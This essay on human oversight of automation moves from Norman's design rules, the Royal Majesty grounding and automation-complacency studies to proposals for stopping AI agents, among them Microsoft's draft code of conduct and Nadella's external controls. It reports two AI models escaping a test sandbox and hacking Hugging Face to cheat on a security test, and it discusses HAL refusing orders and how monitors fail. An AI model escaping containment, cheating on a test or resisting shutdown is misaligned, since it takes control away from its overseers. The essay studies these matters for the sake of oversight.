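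In *The Design of Future Things*, his 2007 book on smart cars and homes, Norman returned to feedback. He gave designers six rules: provide rich and natural signals, be predictable, make output understandable, provide a good conceptual model of how the machine works, make controls correspond naturally to their effects, and keep people continually aware without annoying them. The last is almost exactly what he had wanted for pilots in 1989. He had once wanted equipment to bring up a problem as a colleague does, but by 2007 he doubted that people and machines could hold a real conversation. He preferred the example of a horse and rider, who each feel what the other is doing through the reins. The rider can hold the reins tight and direct every step, or loosen them and let the horse pick its way.

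An afterword adds rules that machines have supposedly written for dealing with people. One is to make people think they are in control. HAL follows this rule very well until it refuses Bowman's request to open the pod bay doors.

Ten years later, in an article for *Research-Technology Management*, Norman criticized the habit of automating whatever engineers can automate and leaving people with the rest. He wanted designers to think less about interfaces and more about teamwork between people and technology. He kept his earlier diagnosis of cockpit automation, but his 2023 book, *Design for a Better World*, called for "humanity-centered" design, which considers societies and the environment as well as the individual user.

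### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

Asaf Degani, who studied cockpit automation at NASA, named his 2004 book *Taming HAL* after the fictional computer, but most of the machines it covers are far more ordinary. One of his cases is the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which the US National Transportation Safety Board had investigated.

The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on June 9, 1995, with 1,509 people aboard. Within an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver lost the satellite signal and switched to dead reckoning, as its designers intended. Starting from the last known position, it calculated each new one from the ship's compass heading and speed. This method does not account for sideways drift from wind and current, so the error grows over time.

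The latitude and longitude on the receiver's screen kept updating. The letters "DR" and "SOL" appeared in small type to show that the position was now a dead-reckoning solution, and the receiver chirped for about a second, but nobody on the bridge acted on either signal.

The autopilot steered by the receiver's positions. Its programmers hadn't made it recognize the receiver's signal that satellite data was missing, so it treated the estimates as real fixes. As a safeguard, it also calculated its own dead-reckoned position and would sound an alarm if the two differed too much. But without satellite data, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they matched while the ship drifted west, and the alarm didn't sound.

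The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, using the same GPS receiver. They also had a Loran-C receiver, which finds a position from radio stations on land and would have exposed the error. They regarded it as a backup in case the GPS failed and didn't know the GPS had failed.

On the second evening, the chief officer expected a buoy that marked the approach to Boston. A buoy appeared on the radar at about the right time, but it was a different one, some 15 miles from the one he expected. The second officer, who took over the watch, never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on course. Lookouts reported lights that didn't belong there, and later blue and white water ahead. The depth alarm could have helped, but somebody had set it to zero. At 10:25 p.m. the ship ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket, 17 miles off course.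 The GPS receiver had been without a satellite signal for about 34 hours. No one was hurt. Repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

This is a worse case of silent automation than the aircraft fuel leak Norman described, in which the control wheel at least moved. On the ship, the display that was wrong was also the most prominent one, and its errors looked exactly like its correct readings.

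Degani draws a machine's modes as a diagram and asks whether the display lets the user tell them apart. The receiver displayed the information needed to distinguish its two modes, but the officers had to notice two abbreviations, know what they meant, and recognize their importance. Woods and Sarter's distinction between data and observability fits this display well.

The officers shared the blame with the designers. One officer reported a buoy he hadn't seen, and any of them could have checked the Loran-C. The Safety Board blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, the company's training and the design of the bridge system.

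The officers also had full authority over the ship. They could have taken the helm at any point in those 34 hours and corrected the course in seconds, but they had no idea that they needed to. An override would have saved them only if something had first made them suspicious. Bowman has the opposite problem outside the pod bay, because he knows what is wrong but can't make HAL obey.

### How well people check a machine that is usually right

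Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this kind of inattention in a laboratory in 1993. Their 24 participants, who were not pilots, steered and managed fuel by hand in a simplified flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, which the participants were supposed to catch.

For some participants, the automation caught faults at a constant rate, either 14 of every 16 or 9 of every 16. For the others, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. Participants with the alternating system caught 82 percent of the faults that the automation missed, compared with only 33 percent for those with the constant system.

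In another version of the experiment, watching the gauges was the only task, and people did it well. So complacency in this experiment came largely from busy people putting their attention elsewhere. This makes Discovery a slightly odd example, because Bowman and Poole have very little else to do. The finding fits the officers of the Royal Majesty better, although even the best automation in the experiment missed one fault in eight. A navigation receiver fails far less often, so people have less reason to keep checking it.

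Language models pose a similar problem, but their mistakes come with fluent explanations. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had been trained in using AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggested diagnoses. Half the physicians received the model's ordinary suggestions. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

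The physicians who received sound suggestions averaged 84.9 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3 percent for those who sometimes received bad ones. The physicians were trained and knew that the model could be wrong, but giving them the final decision didn't reliably filter out its errors. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone. The sample was also small, and a physician with a real patient can order another test or ask a colleague.

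### Shneiderman's two dimensions

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks designers have made this problem harder by wrongly assuming that people must lose control whenever a machine does more. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan, then serving with Norman on NASA's study group, and William Verplank published a list of ten levels from full human control to full automation. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a single scale like this implies this trade-off. He finds the same assumption in the car industry's six levels of self-driving, and admits that his own textbook had repeated it.

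Shneiderman replaces the line with a chart that has two axes, one for automation and one for human control. A piano has little automation and leaves nearly everything to the player, which is what the player wants. An airbag is the reverse, because nobody has time to approve its deployment. Elevators and modern cameras are highly automated, yet people think of themselves as operating them. A surgical robot can increase control by letting a surgeon make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach places. For complex and poorly understood tasks, he wants designers to aim for high levels of both automation and human control.

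The chart helps with Buxton's question to Norman about devices that simply work. Shneiderman places anti-lock brakes among the machines that must act too fast for people to intervene. He accepts this provided designers test such machines extensively and keep monitoring them in use.

He also warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control. His main example of excessive automation is MCAS, software that could push down the nose of Boeing's 737 MAX and contributed to two fatal crashes. It depended on a single sensor. According to Shneiderman, its designers believed that it could not fail, so the manual didn't describe it and pilots weren't trained to override it. People with too much control can also make deadly mistakes, and he approves of interlocks that prevent them. For instance, a jet's thrust reversers engage only when a gauge in the landing gear indicates that the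 plane is on the ground.

Shneiderman's examples show that more automation doesn't always mean less human control, but they are weaker evidence that designers can achieve both in the hardest cases. Elevators and cameras do a narrow job in familiar conditions, and Shneiderman places complex, creative tasks at the research frontier. The chart also needs a stricter definition of control before anyone could place HAL on it. Bowman seems to have a great deal of control for most of the voyage, because HAL does nearly everything he asks. A more accurate measure would be what happens when the person's goals conflict with the machine's.

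Norman wanted people and technology to work as a team, whereas Shneiderman insists that computers are not teammates or collaborators and that designers should make human responsibility clear. The dispute is partly over words, since both want machines that keep people informed, but the words can affect behavior. Poole calls HAL a sixth member of the crew, and when he and Bowman begin to doubt it, they hide in a pod to talk, as they might if they were worried about a colleague's feelings.

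Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, objects more fundamentally to relying on people. In a 2022 article he examined 41 policies that require human oversight of these algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do the job the policies give them, since they follow bad advice and override good advice for bad reasons. Worse, the promise of oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable and shift the blame from the agency that bought it to the employee who was supposed to catch its mistakes.

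Green wants agencies to show that a form of oversight works before they rely on it. This seems right, and a test like the physicians' trial could provide the evidence. Overrides can still be useful, though. A cutoff in Poole's pod would be worth having even if pilots of such pods used it in time on only half the occasions they needed it, but it would be a mistake to give HAL more power because the cutoff exists.

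### Stopping an AI agent

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision, have again raised the question of human authority, in a form closer to the situation aboard Discovery. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft assesses its most advanced models for risks that include "loss of control". The term, which would cover HAL, means that a model undermines human control, for example by deception, until people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down.

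In a November 2025 post, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI promised systems "within limits" instead of an unbounded entity that acts largely on its own. On September 14, 2026, it published a draft of its rules for model behavior, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. The trade magazine THE Journal reported that the draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reported that the draft also forbids models to try to evade human oversight. The code covers only Microsoft's in-house models, and the company was not yet training them on it. Microsoft planned to revise the draft after a public consultation and use it to guide models from 2027.

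A rule like this addresses whether the model will resist being shut off, and if training succeeds, it won't. But people have to trust the training, and the times when they most need to stop a model include those when the training has failed.

A month later, Microsoft's chief executive took up the same concern. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) argues that companies should treat every advanced model as they treat a powerful employee, who might make a mistake or come under someone else's control, and should assume from the start that the model is compromised. He wants an authorized person to be able to stop a model at any time, even partway through a task, and compares this to an emergency brake.

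The most important part of Nadella's proposal is that the controls on what a model can see and do must be outside the model, so that it cannot bypass or tamper with them. He takes this principle from 1970s computer security, not from research on cockpits. Bowman survives for the same reason, since the emergency airlock works without HAL's agreement. The two Microsoft documents therefore complement each other, since the draft code is meant to produce a HAL that would open the doors, and Nadella's proposal would let the crew open them even if HAL refused.

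External controls can fail as well. Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026) describes an incident that July, when two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked into the code-sharing platform Hugging Face to cheat on a security test. Such an environment is supposed to hold whatever the model does. Nadella concedes that more advanced models will need more advanced containment, which the industry has yet to standardize.

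Someone must also know when to pull the brake, and he addresses this more fully in his essay than the slogan suggests. He wants every meaningful action to leave a record that people can read and the model cannot alter. He also wants models to show their reasoning, though he warns that nobody can yet make it consistently faithful to what the model is doing. He thinks no model should verify its own work. Models may check one another, but he recognizes that this can result in one opaque system watching another.

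The Royal Majesty's autopilot had a check of this sort, but it failed because both positions came from the same instruments. Two AI models with similar training could likewise miss the same errors, so Nadella has good reason to insist on using different ones. A complete and accurate log of an agent's actions, such as the records he wants, may run to thousands of lines, and the important line may be as easy to miss as the small "DR" on the ship's bridge. Someone must notice it while the agent is still working, probably after weeks in which the agent has done nothing wrong.

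Stopping an agent halfway through moving a company's records may also do damage, leaving them in a worse state than if it had finished or never begun. Bowman and Poole planned to leave the ship's automatic systems running when they disconnected HAL, but Nadella doesn't explain what should take over from a model that someone has just shut down. A person who fears the consequences of stopping a system is likely to wait too long.
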